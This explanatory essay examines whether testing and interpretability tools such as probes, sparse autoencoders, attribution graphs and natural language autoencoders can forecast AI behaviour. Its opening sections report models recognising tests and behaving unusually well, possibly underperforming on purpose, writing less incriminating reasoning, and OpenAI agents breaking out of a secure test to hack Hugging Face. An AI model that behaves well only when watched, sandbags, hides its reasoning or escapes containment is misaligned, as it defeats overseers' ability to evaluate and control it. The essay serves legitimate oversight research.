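In CoinRun, the agent behaved well in training because two goals happened to coincide. A more capable system might behave well because it knows it is being tested. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Olah quotes in Bergal and Beckstead's call for proposals. Bostrom considers a plan to keep an AI in a controlled environment and release it only if it is friendly and cooperative there. The plan is flawed because a sufficiently intelligent unfriendly AI would also behave well, since release would help it achieve its goals. It would reveal those goals only once people could no longer stop it.

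In terms of probability, a test changes the odds that a system is friendly by the ratio

P(good behaviour | friendly) / P(good behaviour | unfriendly).

If both probabilities are close to 1, the ratio is also close to 1, and the odds barely change however many tests the system passes. The argument applies only to a system that has goals beyond the test, recognises the test and plans accordingly. It doesn't show that any such system exists.

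Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* distinguishes two difficulties. When a change in training reduces the number of deceptive acts that researchers observe, the system may have become more honest or better at avoiding detection. Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who won seven Tours de France while hiding his drug use. In the King Lear problem, a system really behaves well while people have power over it, but nobody can observe in advance how it will behave once it has power over them.

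A machine can behave differently in tests without having any goals. Volkswagen programmed its engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that regulators discovered this by testing cars on the road and examining the device responsible, but points out that nobody can safely test an AI by giving it a real opportunity to seize power.

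Evaluation awareness is a language model's recognition, stated or unstated, that it is probably being tested. By 2025 it was common enough to complicate safety testing. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model remarked on being tested, or refused to answer for that reason, about 13% of the time, and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. Anthropic suspected a fairly innocent mechanism, in which recognising a test makes the model's ethical principles more salient. When researchers suppressed related activity inside the network, misbehaviour increased in some cases, but the model remained at least as well aligned as its predecessors, so awareness explained only part of its improvement.

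Tests are often easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read complete records of its own behaviour and say whether each came from a test or from real use. In every group of conventional tests, it classified at least 98.9% of the records as tests. It also classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests. Many tests were recognisable from exam-style questions or requests for a file named "solution.py". These results measure what the model can recognise when asked, and it may not notice or act on the same things during a test. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 explicitly considered that it might be in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of such tests, depending on the group, and in 0.018% of real conversations.

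*OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a secure test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model will go beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in none.

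The result could mean that Astra respects limits better, that it recognised the test, or both. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, though those samples came from Apollo's own tests. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The card also reports that in a more realistic simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence of improvement, though the improvement is smaller than a fall from 48% to zero.

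OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, states that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and concludes that later versions will always be aware of tests unless OpenAI changes its approach. The quoted statement gives no rate, so his conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its own models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that some could deliberately underperform on them.

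Counting how often a model mentions a test may become less informative. OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor the model, and warns that this reasoning may not stay legible in what the model writes as training proceeds. GPT-6 Astra is already less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. A future fall in mentions of tests could therefore mean that models recognise fewer tests or that they write less about the ones they recognise.

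### Whether running the model is enough

Shen argues that people can trust an AI system without looking inside it. On this view, trusting a system means expecting it to fulfil a contract that specifies the tasks, the distribution of inputs and what counts as success. The level of trust is the estimated probability of success, given the evidence about the system's behaviour. Anyone who can run the system freely on any task and any data can collect that evidence. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and people with pacemakers stop checking their pulse as they gain experience with the device.

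Shen also argues that interpretability would not be enough without such tests. Programmers test complex programs even after reading the code. An explanation of a model may be wrong, so users have to decide whether to trust the explanation as well as the model. Shen cites a study in which people were worse at correcting a model's mistakes when the model was transparent, perhaps because it seemed understandable.

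Underspecification and goal misgeneralisation are consistent with this view. Testers can find the classifier's fault with pictures of spoons without sauce, the medical model's with data from the second hospital, and the CoinRun agent's by moving the coin, all without examining the models' internals. But being able to run a model on any input is of limited use to someone who doesn't know which inputs to try or can't obtain them. Shen grants that running the model may take enormous effort in practice, and that interpretability can then reduce the data needed. For example, someone who learns that a classifier relies on spoons can predict its mistakes on pictures nobody has collected.

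Evaluation awareness looks like a harder case, but Shen's framework addresses part of it well. A model is a fixed function, so the same input and random numbers always produce the same output. The model can behave differently in a test only if the input differs from real use, so no model could recognise a test that perfectly copied a real situation.

Replay comes fairly close to this for ordinary conversations. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, all three measures of evaluation awareness in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real ones. Coding agents are harder to replay because their work depends on files and services outside the conversation, so the team had another model imitate the tool responses. A judge based on GPT-5.4 was then shown pairs of real and imitated records and had to pick the real one. At first it wrongly picked the imitation only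 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about chance, once the imitating model had access to the original record, the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. A more capable model might still detect differences that this judge missed.

A situation can be copied only if it has already occurred or somebody can construct it. Developers can't run an unreleased agent on live systems to see what damage it would do, because the damage would be real. They also can't copy the first occasion on which an AI system could escape human control. Shen distinguishes estimation, where a tester has samples from the situations that matter, from inference, where the tester has to reason from other evidence. Forecasts about that first occasion can only be inferences, and Shen accepts that knowledge of a model's internals can contribute to them.

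## How transparency tools read a model's internals

A developer can record every activation inside a model, but the result is a huge list of unlabelled numbers. Transparency tools turn some of those numbers into something a person can use, such as a score, a diagram or a paragraph of English.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. One part of a layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. Another part, the MLP block, contains the neurons. Each neuron computes one number and adds a fixed pattern, scaled by that number, to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into a probability for every possible next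 token. Researchers often use "an activation" to mean the whole residual stream for one token at one layer.

Suppose a geography teacher tells a chatbot that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks it to confirm. The chatbot says yes, although the capital is Canberra. It may have the fact wrong, or it may agree even though something in its activations marks the claim as false. Among the targets of its interpretability research, Anthropic lists a similar problem, in which a model's stated reasoning differs from what it is actually doing.

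The two explanations predict different behaviour. A chatbot that has the fact wrong should give the same answer to anyone who asks. One that agrees with the user despite having the right information should name Canberra when a neutral user asks for the capital, and it may also endorse other false claims from users who sound confident. A neutral question would show which explanation is right, so this case is convenient for checking a tool, but there is no equally easy way to check whether a model intends to hide something.

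### Probes

A probe takes one activation and returns a score for one property that the researcher chose beforehand. If h is the activation, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The product w · h multiplies each number in h by a matching weight in w and adds up the results. The function σ then converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. To build a probe for false claims, a researcher runs the model on many statements known to be true or false and records h at the end of each. An automatic procedure then adjusts w and b, leaving the model's own weights fixed, until p is close to 1 for the false statements and close to 0 for the true ones.

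Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes activations geometrically. If a model has three neurons whose activations average [0.8, 0, 0.35] when it processes text about cats, that list defines a direction in three-dimensional space. A probe measures how much another activation points in that direction. A real model has thousands of dimensions, so one activation can point partly in many such directions at once.

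For the teacher's question, the researcher would apply the probe at the end of the claim, before the chatbot starts to reply. A score of 0.95 would mean that the activation there resembles those for false statements. Since a probe needs only one multiplication and addition per number, a company could run it on every conversation and count how often the chatbot agrees with claims that score highly. That count could help the company forecast how often it will do so next month. Anthropic has used a probe in a similar way during safety tests of Claude Mythos Preview. It detected evaluation awareness between 8% and 17% of the time, according to Astral Codex Ten.

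A probe with a high score may still be detecting the wrong feature, like the classifier that recognised chocolate sauce by the spoon. If the false statements used to build the probe were also odd or rarely written, w may track oddness instead of falsehood. The probe could then miss "Sydney is the capital of Australia", which is false but often said. Astral Codex Ten adds that a model may have several versions of a concept, such as cats as pets and cats as metaphor, and a probe built on one may miss the others.

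Probes also become less reliable if developers train against them. Suppose developers penalise the model whenever it agrees with a claim that the probe detects as false. Training can then move the same information to another direction, which lowers the probe's score even though the model may still agree with false claims.

### Sparse autoencoders

Using a probe requires knowing which property to look for. Sparse autoencoders are designed to break an activation into many features without labels. Researchers turned to them because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons. In Astral Codex Ten's illustration, neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread", so you can't tell from neuron 1 alone whether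 the network is representing "cat" or "chair".

The autoencoder is a small network that first expands the activation h into a much longer list f and then tries to rebuild h from it:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. Each column of W₂ is the direction that one feature adds to ĥ. Training adjusts the weights and the constants b₁ and b₂ to make the following as small as possible across millions of activations:

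‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every feature the autoencoder uses, so most entries of f end up at zero. Researchers usually fix the length of each column of W₂ at 1, since otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking f and enlarging W₂.

The λ penalty also makes the autoencoder understate features. Suppose h contains an amount c of one feature's direction, and no other feature overlaps with it. Setting the feature to f then gives a loss of (c − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = c − λ/2. Every feature is therefore λ/2 too small, and any feature whose c is below λ/2 is left out. A high λ gives short lists that people can read, but they might omit a weak signal that the teacher's claim is false. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest features.

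For the teacher's message, the output might be "Australian cities" at 4.1, "requests for confirmation" at 2.2 and "common misconceptions" at 0.9. The autoencoder produces only the numbers. A person or another AI model writes the labels after looking at the texts that activate each feature most strongly, so the feature labelled "common misconceptions" might actually respond to quiz questions. If the confirmation feature is active whenever the chatbot endorses a falsehood, a researcher could forecast that the chatbot will endorse more falsehoods when users ask for confirmation, but would still need to test that forecast.

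Astral Codex Ten describes how enthusiasm for these feature lists faded in 2024 and 2025. A feature researchers labelled "God" could activate on any vaguely religious text, or on text with no apparent connection to religion. Different teams got different features from the same model. In practical work such as lie detection, the features generally did no better than simpler methods. Plausible-looking features can appear even in networks with random weights.

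### Circuits and attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't show how the model gets from them to the answer "yes", so researchers look for the circuit that produces it. An attribution graph is a diagram of the parts of the model that contributed to one output on one prompt.

In a common method, researchers replace the model's MLP blocks with a second network that imitates them using sparse features. They then run the prompt and hold fixed the pattern of attention, meaning which tokens the model draws information from. With that pattern fixed, the effect of one feature on a later one is approximately

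contribution of i to j = fᵢ × wᵢⱼ,

where fᵢ is the strength of the earlier feature and wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection. A program calculates these contributions all the way from the words of the prompt to the output and discards the small ones. If the prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph may show "Dallas" leading to "Texas" and then, together with "capital", to "Austin".

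Suppose the graph for the teacher's question shows three contributions to the answer "yes", measured relative to "no": +3 from the request for confirmation, +2 from the user's confident tone and −1 from the misconception feature. The total is +4, so the chatbot agrees. The graph also allows more specific predictions than a list of features. If the contributions add up, a hesitant teacher who asks for confirmation will still get a "yes" (3 − 1 = 2), while a hesitant user who mentions Sydney without asking for confirmation will get a correction (−1).

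Such a forecast may fail because the graph describes a second network that imitates the model, and only on a single prompt. That network never reproduces the model's MLP blocks exactly, and because the graph holds attention fixed, it doesn't explain why the model attended to the words it did. Researchers can avoid using an imitation by building circuits from the model's own neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) credits the research group Transluce with showing in November 2025 that such circuits can be both small and faithful.

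### Ablation and steering

Probes, autoencoders and graphs leave the model as it is. In an intervention, researchers change an activation partway through the computation, let the model carry on from there, and compare its output with the original. Ablation disables something. To remove a direction u of length 1 from an activation, they compute

h′ = h − (h · u)u,

so that nothing in h′ points along u any more. To disable a neuron, they set its activation to zero or to its average. Steering adds a direction v instead:

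h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength.

In the teacher's case, the output is a change in the chatbot's behaviour. Its probability of saying "yes" might fall from 90% to 20% when the researchers remove the direction for requests for confirmation. This directly supports a forecast of how the chatbot will respond to a user who doesn't ask for confirmation, since it shows what the model does without that signal. But such a user will also word the rest of the message differently, so the forecast still needs checking on real messages.

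An intervention with no effect is harder to interpret. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Disabling one neuron that carries "Canberra" might therefore change nothing, because others carry it too. Large interventions, however, can put the network into a state that never occurs in ordinary use, and Astral Codex Ten warns that suppressing every route to a concept also damages other concepts that share those routes.

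Researchers can sometimes steer a model without training a separate tool. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, then used the neurons' fixed patterns as steering directions. These directions steered the model about as well as trained methods did. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

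### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. The researcher inserts an activation into the oracle's input, where a token would normally go, and adds a question in ordinary English. To train the oracle, researchers use questions whose answers they already know, such as what the text that produced the activation was about, and adjust the oracle's weights until it answers correctly. They can then ask questions that were not part of the training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) mentions activation oracles and a related method, LatentQA, as attempts to reveal more of a model's representations than its outputs show.

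An oracle is more flexible than a probe because researchers don't have to build a new oracle for each property. A researcher could give it the activation from the end of the teacher's message and ask, "Is the user's claim correct?" The researcher could then ask it to forecast the assistant's response with the question "Will the assistant agree?"

If the oracle answers that the claim is false, that answer may come from the activation. But the oracle is also a language model, so it may have extracted only the topic, Sydney being the capital, and judged the claim using what it learned about Canberra in its own training. One way to tell is to fine-tune the chatbot until it consistently names Sydney as the capital, even to neutral users, and then give the oracle an activation from that version. If the oracle still answers "false", it is probably relying on its own training.

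### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that needs neither a question nor a known answer. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is English text.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that uses three copies of the same language model. The target model stays frozen and supplies the activation h. The verbalizer takes h and writes an explanation z. The reconstructor receives only z and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training rewards the verbalizer and reconstructor when ĥ is close to h. Nobody knows the correct explanation of an activation, so the method uses the quality of the reconstruction as a proxy for the quality of the explanation.

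In *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, an experiment on the open model Qwen, training had three stages. The verbalizer and the reconstructor each learned from examples first, and only the final stage, reinforcement learning, aimed at better reconstruction. The experiment measured success by the fraction of variance explained, which is

1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation and the sums run over many activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The finished autoencoder reached 0.70.

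For the teacher's message, the explanation might be "The user repeats a common mistake about Australia's capital. A polite confirmation follows." This is much easier to use than a list of scores and could contain something the researcher never thought to ask about. When a Claude model declined to blackmail an engineer in a simulated test, one explanation included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model had not voiced any suspicion. Anthropic also found signs of evaluation awareness in the explanations for 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and for less than 1% of real conversations. Someone forecasting real behaviour from the test could take this as a warning. But the contrast alone doesn't show that the awareness affected the model's work, or even that the explanations reflect more than how test-like the text looks.

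The explanations can also be wrong. One included the false claim that the text contained phrases like "Wearing my white jacket". Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes instead of relying on single claims, and tries to confirm its findings by other methods. The tool also uses a lot of compute, because it writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads.

### Why good reconstruction does not make a description true

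*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that such mistakes follow from how the method defines success. The reconstructor needs enough information to pick out the right activation, and a false sentence can provide that as well as a true one. A house that everybody calls "the old bakery" is easy to find by that name even if nobody ever baked there. Šekrst and Geld compare the explanations with the reasoning that models write before answering and with people's reports on their own minds, all of which are fluent accounts that may not match the process behind the behaviour.

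In the teacher's case, most of the activation probably concerns Australia, capital cities and the request for confirmation. An explanation that covers these topics is enough for the reconstructor to recover most of h. If the explanation describes the user as right instead of mistaken, the reconstruction may be barely less accurate, even though this is the one thing the researcher wanted to know.

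*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this by falsifying a single claim in otherwise true accounts. A stand-in for the reconstructor had to match each account to its activation from among 40, where guessing would succeed 2.5% of the time. It succeeded 95.0% of the time with the true accounts and 94.9% with the falsified ones. Part of the reason is that changing one token of an account turned the rebuilt activation by 1.6 degrees, while the reconstructor's ordinary error was 22 degrees. An error that large can easily hide the effect of adding or removing a crucial "not".

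*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* repeated the training on three open models and found that false claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had expected training to make false claims rarer, because removing a true claim from an explanation hurts the reconstruction more than removing a false one.

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they may also come to share private meanings for words. "The user is right" might become their usual phrase for any activation that precedes agreement, whether or not the user is right. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) measures how much each claim matters by reversing it and seeing how much worse the reconstruction gets. It recognises that a reconstruction can depend on a claim's wording even when the claim is false. It also scores explanations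 with an independent reconstructor, which would not have learned the pair's private meanings.

Other information may be missing because training never rewards it. *Understanding Confabulation* shows that when the score is squared error, a more precise explanation does not score better if it implies the same average activation. For example, if the activation were a single number, one explanation might imply that it is close to 0, and another that it is either −1 or 1 with equal probability. The reconstructor's best guess is 0 in both cases, so training does not reward the verbalizer for distinguishing them. The paper also proposes judging explanations by how well an independent reader can make predictions from them, compared with explanations of other activations, which is much closer to what a forecaster needs.

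### Whether single neurons are readable

Most of these tools exist because researchers gave up on reading neurons one at a time. Nick Cammarata, who helped make the case against reading single neurons and works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that this was a mistake. The best-known evidence for giving up was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks that such neurons seldom mix things arbitrarily. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron responds to V shapes, including the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Cammarata revised his essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars.

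Cammarata's main figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, which counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". This is sensible because a neuron in most recent models multiplies two numbers, each of which can be positive or negative, and the different combinations of signs sometimes do quite different jobs (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026, *GLUScope*). Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures are offshoots of a single job. For example, one neuron at first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

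In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The Hindustan Times gives a closer comparison. The 1.7% came from GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons, and Cammarata now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from that model have one main meaning. Better tools therefore account for much of the rise, though a looser definition of "one meaning" may too. Cammarata accepts that the figures depend on the definition of "one thing" and on the number of weak activations included.

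Goodfire's follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether descriptions of neurons predict the neurons' activity. AI agents described neurons in a larger Qwen model, and another model used the descriptions to distinguish passages in which a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. When a neuron was switched off, replacing its strong activations with ones simulated from its description undid 73% of the repairable damage. These results are better evidence than a plausible label, although distinguishing a relevant passage from random text is a fairly easy test. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

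In Part 1 of their work, published on 23 November, Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons contribute to a model's output, as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. By switching neurons off, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that the many neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent concepts related to it. This supports Cammarata's view that neurons are more readable than researchers had thought, but it is narrower than the claim that each neuron has one job, because someone who knows that the neuron promotes "John" still has to find out which John is meant.

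Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports. Nanda thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. More basically, he objects that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. The Hindustan Times illustrates this with a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires with a neuron for socks. In a more realistic case, every neuron active during the teacher's question might have a clear label such as "Sydney", "capital" or "polite agreement", while the tendency to endorse falsehoods exists only in how the neurons combine.

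The number of neurons makes this worse. When Tigges and colleagues disabled the weakest 92.2% of activations in their model's specialised MLP blocks, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the rise in error within the same limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. If 3% of those 286,000 were unexplained, that would be about 8,600 neurons for every token. Most of them might be unimportant, but anyone arguing that the model is safe would have to show that.

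The choice of texts may also matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and suggests trying gibberish, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model has to learn on the spot. The post also proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Cammarata's figures don't address this, because a neuron can have one clear function on familiar text and another on untested text.

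### Present in the model or driving its behaviour

Suppose a probe gives the teacher's claim a high score for falsehood, and careful checks confirm that it is detecting falsehood rather than oddness. This shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the chatbot uses it when choosing a reply. A probe can read a great deal of information from a model's activations, and much of it may have no effect on the next sentence. Likewise, a feature on an autoencoder's list or a remark in a natural language explanation may describe information that the model doesn't use in its reply.

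Researchers can distinguish between these possibilities by intervening on the model. If they remove the falsehood direction and the chatbot says "yes" exactly as often as before, the information probably played no part in the answer, unless the model kept a copy elsewhere. If the chatbot says "yes" more often, the information was pushing it towards a correction but something else outweighed it. To identify what caused the agreement, the researchers also have to remove the suspected cause, such as the request for confirmation, and see whether the chatbot then names Canberra.

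Steering gives weaker evidence about causes than it seems. If adding a strong "falsehood" direction makes the chatbot correct the teacher, this shows that the direction can affect the model's behaviour. But the model's behaviour in the original conversation may have had a different cause.

Information that a model contains but doesn't use can still help a forecaster. A reliable falsehood probe could flag conversations in which the chatbot is misleading users, even if the chatbot doesn't use the information the probe reads to produce its replies. This works only while the probe's scores continue to track misleading replies. That relation could break down if OpenAI's or Anthropic's next round of training made the chatbot agree for some other reason, or if users began asking differently. A forecaster who knows that requests for confirmation cause the agreement can expect the chatbot to agree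 more with any group of users who make such requests, and can test that prediction on claims about chemistry or tax law.

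## Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs from internal structure

To test whether a model's internals can predict its behaviour on new inputs, researchers need models that behave alike on familiar inputs but differently on new ones. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of such models, all small transformers. They then tried to predict what each model would do with new data by examining its internals while it processed familiar data.

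### Two rules that fit the same data

The models read a string of brackets and answer true or false. Let o(j) be the number of opening brackets among the first j symbols, c(j) the number of closing brackets, and n the length of the string. A model could learn either of two rules:

Equal count: o(n) = c(n)

Nested: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n

The nested rule is the usual one for balanced brackets, in which each closing bracket must match an earlier opening one. The string "())(" breaks this rule but satisfies the other.

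| Position j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| o(j) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| c(j) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| o(j) − c(j) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

There are two brackets of each kind, so the equal-count rule gives "true". But the first three symbols include more closing brackets than opening ones, so the nested rule gives "false".

Every string in the training data satisfied both rules, like "(())", or neither, like "()))". As with the coin in CoinRun, more tests on such strings could not have shown which rule a model had learned. The new data consisted of 1,000 strings that satisfied only the equal-count rule.

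The experiment used 270 trained models, which differed in their number of layers (one to three), number of attention heads (the separate units that make up a layer's attention), random starting weights, order of training data and strength of weight decay, which discourages large weights. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On the new strings, 66 followed the equal-count rule every time, and 28 followed the nested rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18 answered "true" whenever the string began with an opening bracket, which fits neither rule. They can't have relied on that shortcut for familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of those that should be marked "false".

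### Attention patterns as a forecast

Each model produces its answer at a marker that ends the string, so Li and colleagues recorded how much attention each head gave to each bracket from that marker. They call a bracket a violation if the string up to and including it has more closing than opening brackets. A head tracks violations in a string if it puts more attention on every violation than on any other bracket, or less on every violation than on any other bracket. In "())(", only the third bracket is a violation, so a head that puts 70% of its attention there and 10% on each of the others tracks violations, as does one that puts 4% there and 32% on each of the others.

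The team called a head hierarchical if it tracked violations in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of bracket. They reasoned that a model with such a head probably uses a rule that depends on violations.

The presence of a hierarchical head predicted behaviour on the new strings well. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head went on to reject most of the new strings, as the nested rule requires. The absence of a head was weaker evidence, because 32% of the models that rejected most of the new strings did not have one.

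A forecaster who knew only how the model was trained might do just as well. The team therefore compared three forecasts, scoring each by how often it ranked a model that followed the nested rule above one that did not. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Information used for the forecast | Models chosen at random | Models with a new combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
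| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the forecaster had already seen models trained with the same settings, those settings gave the best forecast, and there was no need to examine the model's internals. For a new combination of settings, the settings were almost useless as a predictor, but the internals still helped. A developer who has just changed a model's design is working with a new combination.

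The statistics in the middle row include the largest attention weight and the average position that a head attends to, but nothing about violations, yet they predicted slightly better than the heads that people could interpret. This complicates the case for interpretability, because it shows that a forecaster can benefit from a model's internals without understanding them. However, using the statistics required a classifier trained on models whose behaviour on new strings was already known, whereas the hierarchical heads came from an idea about how a model might apply the rule.

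In a second experiment, 79 larger models turned English statements into questions. A model could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules give the same question for "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", but different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

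On familiar sentences, 59 of the models had a head that consistently put more than 20% of its attention on the main auxiliary. Of these models, 76% mostly used the main-clause rule on new sentences, and they made up 85% of all the models that did so. That works out to about 45 of the 59 models with the head, compared with about 8 of the 20 without it. The head is useful evidence, but much less decisive than in the bracket experiment.

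### Patterns that work against the rule they predict

The natural explanation is that hierarchical heads carry out the nested rule. To test this by ablation, Li and colleagues made every head in a bracket model attend equally to all earlier tokens, which removes any pattern of attention to violations, and measured how the model's answers changed.

The effect of ablation depended on the type of head. A violation-detecting head always pays more attention to violations. A sign-matching head does so only if the whole string has more closing brackets than opening ones, and otherwise favours the other brackets. In "())(", the violation-detecting head favours the third bracket and the sign-matching head favours the other three. The presence of either type predicts that a model will follow the nested rule. But after ablation, models with violation-detecting heads followed the rule less often, while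 models with sign-matching heads followed it more often, because the sign-matching pattern had been suppressing it.

Li and colleagues compare their approach to one in genetics, where red hair is linked to how people respond to painkillers. A doctor can use the link even though dyeing a patient's hair would not change the response. They suggest sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning the nested rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

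The surprising reversal depends on classifying heads by their behaviour on the new strings, but a forecaster has only the familiar ones. When heads were classified by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablation tended to weaken the nested rule for both types. This may be partly because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on the new ones. The question-forming models showed no reversal either. Ablating their predictive heads changed their use of the main-clause rule by less than one percentage point on average, so those heads were predictive of the rule but had little effect on its use.

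Ablation on familiar data would also have been a poor guide to what mattered on new data. Ablation lowered the bracket models' accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and the correlation between its effects on familiar and new strings was 0.24. Li and colleagues suspect that models have backup mechanisms that compensate for the loss on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. The correlation may also be low because the effects on familiar strings were too small to vary much.

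Li and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are artificial and have known rules. They expect the method to be harder to use on larger models, where individual heads have less distinct roles, and on realistic tasks, where nobody knows which rules to look for. They also acknowledge that they needed hundreds of models to find the patterns, and a company with one new frontier model doesn't have 270 versions of it to compare.

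### Checking whether a mechanism still works

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with one realistic model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to predict which of its answers would be correct. Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, starts with an algorithm the model is thought to use. For example, to decide whether a price lies within a range, the model could check whether the price is above the lower limit and below the upper one.

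The researchers first find the part of the activations that represents an intermediate result, such as "below the upper limit". They do this by copying part of the activations from one prompt into another and checking that the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. Suppose a new prompt then asks whether an item that costs 12 lira is priced between 5 and 9 lira, when the familiar prompts were all in dollars. The researchers copy the "below the upper limit" part from the lira prompt into familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, such as one about a 7-dollar item and the same limits. If the model has made the comparison properly, its answer to the familiar prompt should change from "yes" to "no". The score for the new prompt is

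(number of copies that produce the predicted answer) / (number of copies made).

A high score suggests that the mechanism still works on the new prompt, so the answer is probably right.

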